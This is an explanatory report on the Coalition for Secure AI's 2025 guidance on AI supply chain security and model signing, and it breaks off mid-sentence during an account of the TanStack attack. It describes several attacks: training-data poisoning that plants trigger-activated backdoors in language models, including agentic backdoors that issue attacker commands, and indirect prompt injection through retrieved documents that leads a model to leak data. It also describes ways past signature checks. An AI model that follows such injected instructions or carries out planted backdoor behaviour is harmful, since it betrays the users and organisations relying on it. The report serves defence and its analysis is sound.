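# CoSAI's guidance on software supply chain security for AI

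## The coalition, its two supply chain papers and the terms they use

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a group of mostly technology companies that publishes guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers. One of its working groups deals with the AI supply chain, which means the data, models, application code and infrastructure that go into an AI system before and during use, and the parties that supply them. That group published two papers in 2025. One describes the threats to the supply chain and the controls against them. The other explains how a model's maker can sign the model so that anyone who downloads it can detect later changes.

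### Who runs CoSAI and how it approves a paper

Google presented the coalition on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum. Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that the company had been assembling the group for a year. OASIS Open (2024), the standards consortium that hosts CoSAI, named six founding Premier Sponsors: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. The other founding sponsors were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. By June 2025 the coalition had 45 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025).

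CoSAI has four workstreams. Both papers come from Workstream 1, which covers software supply chain security for AI systems. Workstream 2 helps defenders prepare for attacks that use AI, and Workstream 3 develops checklists and risk assessments for AI security governance. CoSAI added Workstream 4 in June 2025 to cover agentic systems, meaning AI that acts with some autonomy.

Anyone who signs a contributor agreement may contribute to a paper, whether or not their employer sponsors the coalition. Contributors draft the papers in public GitHub repositories. Under the governance rules in CoSAI (2024), anyone proposing a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments. Once the contributors agree on a finished draft, the workstream's leads request a five-day review from the Technical Steering Committee and the Project Governing Board. The committee votes first, and the board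 then holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), the board must also give contributors fourteen days' notice before it decides on an official release. CoSAI amended its rules in October 2025, after both papers had passed, so some of these details may have differed for them.

Anyone can help write CoSAI's papers, but the board approves them. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member of the board, and the steering committee appoints one more, who must come from its non-sponsor seats. The sponsors therefore decide almost alone what CoSAI publishes. Three outside bodies joined the steering committee in 2026: the security group OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance (CoSAI, 2026). Their arrival broadens the technical advice but doesn't change the sponsors' majority on the board.

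### The two papers and their status

The board approved CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) on 12 June 2025. Two of its three editors work at Google and the third at HiddenLayer, an AI security company. The paper follows a model from data collection through training to its use in an application, and describes threats and mitigations for each stage. It ends with advice for executives, security staff and AI researchers. CoSAI promises to keep the paper current. Version 1.0 has an unfilled placeholder where a reference to further material should be.

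CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* followed on 29 September 2025, with two editors from Google, two from Thomson Reuters and one from NVIDIA. It aims to let model producers, who make and sign models, establish trust with model consumers, who check and use them. A company that adapts someone else's model and passes on the result is both. The editors' employers have a stake in the advice. NVIDIA helped to define OMS, the signature format that the paper recommends, and the paper's one case study of adoption is NVIDIA's own. These ties don't make the engineering wrong, but they mean that the recommendation is not an outside evaluation.

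The signing paper ends with a notice that it is a "Non-Standards Track Work Product". OASIS Open reserves its standards track for documents that may become formal standards. According to the *OASIS TC Handbook*, these documents need a conformance section, a set of numbered clauses that every implementation must satisfy. For its technical committees, OASIS Open defines documents off that track as "informative and explanatory in nature". CoSAI is an "open project", not a technical committee, but the practical result is the same. Neither paper has a conformance section, so products can't be tested or companies certified against them. When CoSAI writes that model consumers "must" verify a signature, it is giving advice.

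Both papers also have the same limited scope. CoSAI covers only the secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems, with an emphasis on unauthorised access, tampering and misuse. It excludes safety, ethics, fairness, bias detection, explainability, consumer privacy, misinformation and hallucinations. It also excludes harmful content, including abusive text and the use of a model to write malware or phishing messages. CoSAI considers these topics important but leaves them to others. For example, a hospital chatbot that gives dangerous advice is within scope if an intruder altered the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but not if the maker trained the model carelessly and delivered it intact.

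### What went wrong at SolarWinds

Supply chain attacks are older than current AI systems. Most software reaches users as a finished package. Developers write source code, a build platform turns that code and components from elsewhere into a program, and a download site distributes it. A customer who installs the program is trusting every person and machine involved in these steps, not only the developers.

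Attackers exploited this trust at SolarWinds, a software company. They compromised its build platform and installed an implant that injected malicious behaviour during each build. A reviewer could have read every line of the source code and missed the attack, because the malicious behaviour was added only afterwards. The case is one of the examples in SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), a supply chain security specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

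CoSAI's signing paper also cites SolarWinds, but as an example of leaked signing keys, which allowed attackers to sign malicious files. SLSA's account does not mention a stolen key, and an attack of that kind does not need one, because a company that signs whatever its build platform produces will also sign files the implant has corrupted. SolarWinds is therefore a poor example of a key leak, and the difference affects the remedy. Short-lived signing certificates, which CoSAI describes as an emerging standard, reduce the damage a thief can do with a stolen key, but they offer no protection when the build platform itself produces the corrupted files.

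### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

In software security, an artifact is a file or set of files that someone produces and passes on, such as a dataset, a software package or a set of model weights. The basic tool for checking an artifact is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash whether the file is a one-line note or a model of several hundred gigabytes, and any change to the file changes the hash. Someone who downloads a file can compute its hash and compare it with the one the producer published. However, an intruder who can replace the file on a website can often replace the published hash too.

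A digital signature closes this gap. The producer signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not the quality of the file when it was signed.

Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and how its producer made it. SLSA's version names the entity that built the artifact, the process it used and the inputs. An unsigned record is easy to forge, so producers turn it into an attestation, which is a signed statement about an artifact, tied to the signer's identity. "Company A trained this model on dataset D" can be an attestation, and so can a benchmark score. The statement may still be false, but a consumer who discovers this knows who signed it and, as CoSAI notes, can trust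 that signer less.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company with good SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that library. An AI-SBOM adds models and datasets to the list. SLSA compares the SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and its own requirements to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible.

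Those requirements come in levels. The levels for building software are the ones that matter most here:

| Build level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance for the package, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as a build from the wrong version of the code |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
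| L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the steps a user defines | Tampering during the build |

The SolarWinds implant worked during the build, so L2 does not protect against it. Even the higher levels are meant only to make such an attack more difficult. A level also applies to a single build, so a package at L3 may contain components at L0. No level shows whether the developers wrote sound code or meant well.

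Workstream 1 set out to apply this approach to AI. At the launch, Adkins and Venables said it would expand on SLSA and on SSDF, a set of secure development practices from the US standards agency NIST. The first paper left adapting SLSA to model development for later work. SLSA has since added a set of levels for source code in version 1.2, released in November 2025, and SLSA (2025) lists build environments and dependencies as the next areas of development. None of these areas is specific to AI models.

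### Why AI differs from other software

CoSAI's case for separate guidance starts with a model's weights, which are set during training. What the model has learned is spread across all of them, whereas conventional software keeps sensitive information in particular memory locations. An engineer therefore cannot find the part of a model responsible for a given answer, and tampering is hard to detect. CoSAI warns that changes to a few weights may have little noticeable effect until, past some threshold, they alter the model's behaviour dramatically.

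Models and compiled programs are both hard to read, but a compiled program has source code that people can review, and for some programs an independent party can repeat the build and check that the result matches bit for bit. A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training code and training data, and reading those does not tell a reviewer how the finished weights will behave. Repeating the training of a large model as a check would also take a great deal of computing time. This difference seems to be the strongest part of CoSAI's case, although the first paper argues it from general principles and its opening chapter cites no incident or measurement.

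Another difference is that a model gets its behaviour from its training data, whereas an ordinary program's instructions don't change when it processes data. An attacker can therefore change a model without breaking into any system, for example by placing text on web pages that a developer's crawler will later collect. CoSAI says a few carefully made examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under specific conditions and so tends to escape testing. It also wants developers to cryptographically record the proportions of training data from each type of source, such as 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums, because anyone who can change the mix can change the model's outputs.

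A compromise also has different consequences in AI than in other software. A manipulated model can distort many decisions at once, and its failures are often subtle. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, monitoring may have to cover whole sessions, whereas a single observation would be enough for other software. CoSAI adds that the risk is greater in agentic systems, where a compromised model can take harmful actions without a person approving each one.

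CoSAI's remaining argument is that when something goes wrong, it will be hard to establish who was at fault, and therefore hard to set security standards and assign legal liability. One organisation may collect the data, another may train the model, and a third may build it into a banking or healthcare application that runs on a cloud provider's machines. Ordinary software also has long chains of suppliers, which is much of the reason for SBOMs, so AI differs here only in degree. But the opacity of the weights makes the problem worse. Engineers can often trace a flaw in a library to a particular line and the change that introduced it. A backdoor in a model might come from the original training data, later training at another company, or tampering in storage, and the weights alone may not reveal which.

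## The threats to an AI supply chain and the controls CoSAI recommends

In its June 2025 paper, CoSAI sorts threats by the part of the supply chain they affect (data, model, application or infrastructure) and by the stage at which they arise. The first stage, model generation, runs from collecting data to training and storing a model. In the second, model integration and consumption, an organisation takes a finished model, often fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) and builds it into a working system.

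Each combination of part and stage has its own table. The eight tables contain 36 entries, each with a description, a mitigation and the likely impact. This selection pairs some of the threats with CoSAI's controls:

| Part | Model generation | Model integration and consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned training data: provenance records, access controls, integrity checks | Sensitive information in a model's answers: output filters, limits on repeated similar queries |
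| Model | Tampered architecture code: review by two people. Tampered weights: storage access controls, signatures | Missing or false provenance: a ban on deploying models without proper records |
| Application | Unsafe file formats: a format policy, automated scanning | Indirect prompt injection: access controls on data sources, content filters |
| Infrastructure | Manipulated checkpoints: cryptographic verification of training files | Corrupted caches of stored answers: integrity checks, regular refreshes |

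The division by stage is useful because different people have to act at each stage. Poisoned data, for example, is a problem both for the developer who assembles a training set and for the company whose live system reads outside sources. But CoSAI wrote the infrastructure table for model generation mainly for customers of hosted models, so it offers little that a company training its own models can act on. The tables also overlap. Six of the 36 entries, spread over four tables, describe faulty, compromised or abandoned third-party software in different words.

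### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means changing training data to alter how a model behaves. CoSAI describes several ways to do this besides planting text on web pages for crawlers to collect. Some datasets link to data at outside web addresses, so whoever later controls an address can change what a developer downloads. Someone who cleans or labels the data can slip in errors, and an intruder with write access to the storage can overwrite the files.

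An attacker can also leave every document unaltered and change the mixture weights, the shares of training data that come from each type of source. Suppose a developer plans to take 5% from web forums, and an attacker with access to the training configuration raises this to 25%. Forum posts, including any the attacker has planted, would then have five times their planned share. Checks on individual files would not detect the change, but comparing the mix used with its cryptographic record could reveal it.

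CoSAI's main defence against poisoning is to track provenance through every source and processing step, keep the data under version control, and log each write to storage. This works well against tampering inside the developer's own systems, because an altered file no longer matches its recorded hash. It is much less effective against text that an attacker posted before the crawler arrived, since the record will correctly show that the text came from a public website and has not changed since. Once someone has discovered the attack, the developer can use the record to remove everything from that site, but it doesn't identify the poison beforehand.

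Experiments suggest that this gap matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, although 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training data. Developers can't count on a bigger dataset to dilute the poison. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, however. In a related experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

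The further training a developer does before release might remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this by poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data, then using only clean data to turn each model into an agent. Their model of 4 billion parameters issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After initial training, poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. CoSAI also recommends adversarial testing, but testers who don't know the trigger may never find it.

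In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could get that much text into a training set through comment sections. They used simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Together, these figures imply a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

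The two 2026 studies differ on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, whereas Graf and colleagues found that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. One study planted a response to a specific trigger and the other planted a general preference for one company over its rival, which may explain the difference. All the models were much smaller than today's leading ones. The evidence supports CoSAI's decision to treat web poisoning as a real threat, but none of these experiments tested the provenance controls CoSAI recommends.

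### Tampered architecture code

A model's architecture is the structure in which its weights operate, including the number and type of its layers. Engineers define it in ordinary source code, using a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. An insider can add code that does nothing until the model receives a particular input. This backdoor needs no poisoned data, and retraining the model on clean data would not remove it.

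CoSAI is particularly concerned about systems that let developers use local, unreviewed changes in a production training run. An insider could edit a private copy of the code, start the training job from that copy and leave the shared repository unchanged. Reviewers would then be reading code that differs from what the machine ran, as at SolarWinds.

CoSAI recommends two-person code review and a source repository with access controls. These controls work only if the training system also rejects any code that has not been through the repository. With that addition they suit the threat well, because reviewers can read source code. However, they cover only the organisation's own code, and training also runs the framework, its libraries and precompiled programs for specialised chips. For these, CoSAI advises engineers to pin exact versions, verify their hashes and scan them for vulnerabilities,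 though scans for known flaws will miss new ones.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, and developers have often used it for models. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and Python runs them when it loads the file. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a model, upload it to a public hub such as Hugging Face, and wait for someone to load it. The commands then run with the permissions of that person's program. CoSAI warns that machines that convert models between formats face the same risk.

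CoSAI wants organisations to prohibit unsafe formats and suggests JSON, Protocol Buffers, ONNX and SavedModel as alternatives that work similarly "without the associated security risks". This is wrong for SavedModel, a format from Google's TensorFlow framework. TensorFlow's security documentation tells users to assume that loading an untrusted SavedModel "effectively executes arbitrary code". The file contains a graph of computations, which is in effect a program. The documentation also advises running untrusted models only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, cites the same documentation in a note on a code injection flaw in Keras 2, another machine learning tool, and compares that flaw to the problems with pickle.

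A company that followed CoSAI's advice literally could ban pickle, accept SavedModel files from strangers and still run hostile code. Safetensors would have been a better replacement for pickle because it stores weights and a short description but no program. CoSAI mentions safetensors elsewhere as a common storage format but leaves it out of the list of alternatives. Even with safetensors, developers have to make sure their loading library doesn't fetch and run code published alongside the weights.

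Developers often neglect such precautions. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 public GitHub repositories. They analysed recurring ways that 1,156 Python files used flagged models, and found no check of a model's hash or origin in any of them. In 533 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could run hidden commands. The developer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard in 261 of these, and the loading function didn't offer one in the other 272. Four further cases involved unsafe SavedModel files.

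These numbers measure exposure, not successful attacks. A scanner's flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and the flagged model with the most references is one of Hugging Face's own test files. Judging by these numbers, though, a written policy on file formats will probably achieve little unless the loading software enforces it.

### Instructions hidden in retrieved documents

Many companies connect a model to their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system finds the documents with embeddings most similar to the question's and adds their text to the prompt alongside the question.

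This allows an attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in a document that the system is likely to retrieve, such as instructions to collect confidential information and send it elsewhere. CoSAI notes that the instructions may also be hidden in an image. When an employee later asks an innocent question, the system retrieves the document, and the model may follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from the employee. The same can happen with web searches and the output of other tools. The attack is a supply chain threat because an outside party supplies the documents as data while the system is in use.

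CoSAI recommends strong authentication for outside data sources and filters that look for injected instructions. Authentication helps with an internal archive but does little for a system that searches the open web, where anyone can publish. Filters that look for known patterns can miss new wording. To limit the damage when both fail, CoSAI also recommends giving the model only the permissions it needs and, where possible, restricting it to functions that read information without changing anything. Even with these limits, a model that can both read private files and request web pages could leak a secret by including it in a web address.

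CoSAI also proposes recording which software functions an AI system uses during development, so that unusual calls later, such as an unexpected attempt to open a file or a network connection, raise an alarm. The method should work best for a system with a narrow job. An agent that browses the web and edits files makes such calls routinely, so an attacker's commands would be harder to distinguish from its normal work.

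### An insider and a saved checkpoint

Training a large model takes a long time, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, from which it can resume after a crash. CoSAI describes an insider who alters a recent checkpoint and then forces a restart, so that the company's own pipeline loads the altered weights. CoSAI mentions this example only briefly, but its controls would apply at different points in the attack.

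The insider first needs permission to write to the checkpoint storage. If only the training job has that permission, access controls stop the attack here, unless the insider is an administrator or has taken over the job's account. If the insider overwrites the file, a tamper-evident log records the change but doesn't block it, so the log helps only if someone checks it in time. CoSAI offers no control aimed at the forced restart.

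CoSAI recommends that producers sign each checkpoint and verify it before further training. If an insider alters the weights, they no longer match the signature, so the program should reject the checkpoint when loading it and go back to an earlier copy. This works even if the access controls have failed, unless the insider can also use the signing key, for instance because the training job's account holds it.

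If the program skips the check, training continues from the manipulated weights and the company signs the finished model. Customers who verify the signature will find it valid, because nobody has altered the model since the company signed it. Signing only the final model would therefore not protect against this attack.

### Who should do what

CoSAI closes with separate advice for executives, security staff and AI engineers. Executives should find out where their organisation and its vendors use AI, form a governance team from several departments, create a body to oversee ethics and risk, and learn enough about AI to supervise it. They should also plan for the loss of important suppliers. Security staff should protect training, fine-tuning and the running model, extend their existing supply chain procedures to AI, and set rules for which risks to accept from open and commercial models.

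The advice to engineers is the thinnest. CoSAI tells them to recognise that models depend on many other components, to document models in a standard form such as a model card, and to involve security staff early. Engineers choose file formats and write the code that resumes a training run, but the closing list for them mentions neither, so they have to find those controls in the earlier tables.

Duties also depend on where the model runs. An organisation that hosts a model on its own premises is responsible for everything, including checking that nobody tampered with the hardware before it arrived. CoSAI recommends secure boot, in which a machine checks the signatures on its software as it starts. On rented cloud machines, the provider looks after the buildings, servers and physical network, while the customer secures the operating system, the application interfaces and the access settings.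 CoSAI considers mistakes in these settings a major risk.

With a managed service, the provider also runs the model. The customer still controls who may use the service and oversees what data goes in, but sees little of what happens inside. It can't verify a training checkpoint, so it has to rely on contracts, audit reports and the provider's evidence. CoSAI's 2025 guidance describes this division in general terms. In May 2026, CoSAI's board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from Workstream 2. According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, the framework divides AI systems into five layers and assigns exactly one responsible party to each component. This more directly addresses the problem of unclear accountability that CoSAI raised in 2025.

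### Weaknesses of the threat model

Several of the 36 entries involve no attacker. They include data drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, fine-tuning on irrelevant data, and training on copyrighted material. These can cost a company a great deal, but they call for different remedies than attacks do. For drift, CoSAI recommends monitoring and scheduled retraining, though poisoned data can enter each time a model is retrained. Two entries cover the use of people's data without consent and personal information in user feedback, although CoSAI places consumer privacy outside its scope.

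CoSAI also doesn't rank the threats by likelihood or by what an attacker would need. Posting comments on websites requires no special access, while overwriting a checkpoint requires write access to a company's storage. A security team with a small budget needs to know these differences. In a shorter summary, CoSAI (2025) comes closer to setting priorities by naming six controls as the minimum defence: data provenance, model signing, adversarial testing, monitoring of model behaviour, checks on third parties and protection of the serving infrastructure. It recommends starting with provenance and signing.

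That order suits a company that trains models. A company that only downloads them can't build provenance records for training data it has never seen, and would probably gain more at first from refusing unsafe file formats, which is not among the six. CoSAI also gives no measurements of how often any control stops an attack, what it costs or how many false alarms it causes. The summary gives no source for its claim that many organisations find three to five times as many AI deployments as they first estimated.

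OASIS Open introduced the paper as CoSAI's first "landscape paper", and CoSAI means to update it, so it can reasonably list threats broadly and leave the ranking for later. The SavedModel error is harder to excuse, because it could lead a reader to run hostile code and a one-line correction would fix it.

The promised updates have been slow to appear. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed six publications, none of them a revision of this paper. Workstream 1's next announced document is a maturity model for the integrity of AI artifacts. The unfilled reference in version 1.0 was supposed to point to more material on other security frameworks. CoSAI may instead make some of the updates in the Risk Map, a structured guide to AI security risks and their mitigation. Google donated the Risk Map in September 2025, and CoSAI (2025) has promised to update it continuously.

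## How CoSAI wants models signed and their origins recorded

CoSAI wants model producers to keep records of their training data and software, and to sign the models they release. Its June 2025 paper describes the records but defers discussion of signing. Its September 2025 paper explains how to sign models.

### Records of data and software

CoSAI recommends a manifest that identifies everything in the training set. The manifest lists each source's exact version, its origin (a web address, a repository or a data broker) and a hash of its content. It also includes token counts (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and every transformation the developer applied to the raw data. CoSAI also wants developers to record the mixture weights and similar provenance for validation and fine-tuning data.

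If someone discovers planted articles in a news archive, a company with such manifests can look up which of its models trained on that version of the archive and how many tokens the archive contributed. CoSAI lists what a manifest should contain but doesn't define a file format, so one company's software may not be able to read another's manifests. It also doesn't discuss how a developer could let outsiders audit a manifest without revealing data sources it wants to keep secret.

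Software needs its own records because a framework such as PyTorch relies on many libraries, which in turn rely on others. CoSAI accepts that machine learning engineers can't track every library version themselves. It recommends SBOMs and SLSA provenance, combined in GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition), a tool that security staff can search, though the search will miss any component that nobody recorded. Automated checks can then look for outdated versions, known vulnerabilities and reported attacks. CoSAI also wants a list of tools and libraries for every training run, so that a company can trace a flaw in one of them to the models trained with it.

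### Three kinds of signed claim

The September paper builds on what it calls the claimant model. A producer makes claims about an artifact and signs them as attestations, and each consumer decides whose claims to trust. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of claim | What the signer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has this hash | "These are the weights we released" |
| Provenance | This process produced the model from these inputs | "We fine-tuned model M on dataset D" |
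| Generic property | The model has this property | "The model scored 81% on benchmark T" |

A consumer can easily check an integrity claim by computing the hash again, but checking a benchmark score means running the test, and checking a provenance claim could mean repeating the training. A signed claim can still be false, so CoSAI goes too far when it writes that if the signature is valid, "consumers can believe the information contained in the attestation". Fear of losing consumers' trust may deter a large company from signing false claims, but an anonymous uploader can come back under another name.

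### Signing a model and checking the signature

CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. A further attestation at publication is also worthwhile. Signing takes six steps:

1. The signing program computes a hash of each file. One hash for the whole set is enough for a small model, but separate hashes allow the program to process files in parallel. They also let a consumer check only the files it needs. For extremely large models, the program can hash portions of a file separately.
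2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest in canonical form, meaning one fixed layout, because two differently arranged copies of the same list would not match the same signature. It can also compute a root hash, a single hash that other documents can use to refer to the whole model.
4. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about artifacts.
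5. It signs the statement and puts both in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the envelope avoids having one file for the manifest and another for the signature.
6. It adds the certificate or other material needed for verification and saves everything in a file separate from the model. The model's own files don't change, so the method works for any model format.

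The producer can sign with a conventional key, which must stay secret as long as it is in use, or with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the second option works. The developer or training program first gets a token from an identity provider, a service that confirms who they are. Sigstore exchanges the token for a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. It then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, and proof of that entry lets consumers verify the model after the certificate expires. The log also makes it visible if a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name. Sigstore presents this as a way to stop such releases, but it still depends on someone at the company watching the log.

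A consumer's software should first check the signer's identity against the organisation's policy, then verify the signature, compute the hashes of the files on disk and compare them with the manifest. The policy can set other conditions, such as a ban on pickle files. In the Sigstore example in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, the user has to name both the expected signer and the identity provider. Without that step, the software would accept any valid signature, including an attacker's.

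CoSAI wants consumers to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) measured how much time hashing adds in KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of machines. Hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Hashing during the download is faster, but another program with access to the same storage could alter the files before they are loaded. CoSAI's second check leaves less time for this to happen, but the machine has to read the whole model again.

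### Why CoSAI recommends OMS

The format described above is OMS. CoSAI considered several alternatives for the manifest, including SPDX (a standard for SBOMs) and the container image format, and found that they do more than a model signature needs. Among signature formats, it says PKCS#7 produces large signatures and COSE is complex to implement. The Notary Project suits companies that already use Docker containers, but most machine learning developers prefer to distribute models outside containers. AWS Signer ties its users to Amazon's cloud.

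OMS works with any model format and either type of key, and producers can extend it, for example to include a model card. One signature covers all the files, so consumers don't have to collect and check several. These are good practical reasons, but CoSAI's comparison is brief and includes no measurements of speed or signature size. CoSAI also says that in-toto doesn't scale to large models, although OMS uses in-toto's statement format. CoSAI may be objecting to in-toto's wider system for signing each step of a supply chain, but it doesn't explain.

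### An example with four files

Suppose company A publishes a model as four files: the weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a chat template that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. The company signs a manifest of all four files and uploads everything to a hub. A malicious employee at the hub then adds a hidden instruction to the chat template.

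Company B downloads the model and checks it. Three hashes match the manifest, but the template's does not, so the check fails. If the employee also puts the new hash in the manifest, A's signature is no longer valid. If the employee signs the new manifest with another key, the signature is valid but doesn't belong to A. The attack fails each time, as long as B runs the check and knows whose signature to expect.

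If a publisher signs only a model's weights, users can't rely on the signature to detect changes to the other files. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some of their files and leave out templates and metadata. The attack in that study exploits this omission, and signing and verifying the whole release prevents it.

B now gets an unaltered copy and fine-tunes it to handle insurance claims. A's signature doesn't cover the new weights, so B signs its own manifest. B also signs a provenance claim that lists the root hash of A's model as an input. A customer can verify B's signature, follow the link and verify A's. If A later finds a backdoor in its model, the customer can tell that B's model may have inherited it. The customer still has to trust B's claim that it started from A's model. At the time of CoSAI's paper, the OMS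 software did not yet support signed provenance claims like B's, though its developers planned to add them.

### What passes the check

CoSAI claims that with signing, the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated", and that distributors "cannot harm the trust relationship" between producer and consumer. In the example, the hub couldn't change a file without B noticing, but a hub can still do harm without changing any file that A signed.

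Suppose A discovers a backdoor in version 1 and releases a clean version 2. The hub can still serve version 1, with its original signature, under version 2's name. The signature is A's and every hash matches, so B installs the backdoored version. B could prevent this by pinning, which means specifying in advance the exact hash it expects, but only if B learns the right hash through a channel the hub doesn't control. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe support both pinning and signature checks.

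The hub could also substitute its own model and sign it as "Company A Research". A strict policy would reject this signer, but a policy that accepts any valid signature, or any name resembling Company A's, would not. The hub could instead delete the signature, which would succeed against any consumer that still accepts unsigned models. CoSAI leaves these policies to each consumer.

Its claim therefore holds only for consumers who check every file against the right signer's manifest and so will detect an alteration. Nguyen and colleagues' study of public code suggests that many consumers don't check at all.

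Signing also can't help when the model was bad from the start. If A trained on poisoned web pages, its signature on the resulting model is still valid, and so is B's on the fine-tuned version. CoSAI is therefore wrong to say that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can help a producer show that someone else altered its model later, but if the fault was already there, the signature is evidence that the producer released the faulty model.

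### Copies that the producer didn't sign

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores the weights at lower precision so they fit on an ordinary computer. Often a third party makes the copy, and the original signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign its own file, but that signature doesn't prove the file is a faithful copy of the original. To check that, someone would have to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

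In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment that produced the file.

However, the problem looks solvable. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, details of how the publisher had quantized each part. They then reproduced seven of the eight quantized files bit for bit on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

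These copies matter for CoSAI's claim about distributors because CoSAI suggests that hubs could convert models to new formats. A hub that converts a model becomes a producer, so consumers have to trust it with the model's content as well as its delivery.

### Maturity levels and adoption

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, a company signs each model as a sealed package, as A did. Level 2 adds links between a model and the things it depends on, like B's link to A's model. At level 3, the company signs detailed statements about how it trained the model, what properties the model has and which rules it complies with. Software then enforces policies, for instance by rejecting models trained on untrusted data.

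Business partners will often be at different levels. If A had published no provenance, B could document only its own fine-tuning, and the customer could not trace the model back any further. The levels are also too loosely defined for an outsider to judge whether a company has reached one. Workstream 1's planned Artifact Integrity Maturity Model (AIMM) might provide firmer criteria. CoSAI listed it as "coming soon" in mid-2026, but it had apparently not come out by early December.

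NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to its case study in the signing paper, every NVIDIA model published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. NVIDIA both makes the models and runs the catalogue, which makes signing easier than on a hub with many unrelated uploaders. The company calls the integration "seamless" but doesn't report how many customers verify the signatures.

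There is little evidence from other hubs. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, reported after the format's release that Google was working on a prototype. The developers designed their software so that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face could verify models on upload and show the result on the model's page, but this was a proposal. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked secrets, which can catch some harmful files but doesn't establish who made a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no other hub with comparable documented measures.

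Red Hat offers a tool that checks OMS signatures before a model starts running on a cluster. Users have to point it at the right models, and it doesn't control the download. In July 2026, Kliukovkin described signature enforcement during downloads as still manual. His proposal to build enforcement into KServe was under review.

### The TanStack attack

An attack on ordinary software in May 2026 showed how malware can carry a valid signature and accurate provenance. TanStack publishes JavaScript libraries through the package registry npm and used GitHub's automated service to build and release them. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker first submitted a proposed code change, and a misconfigured job ran the attacker's code with the main project's permissions. That code then planted files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. When the release job loaded the cache, the attacker's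 code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages.

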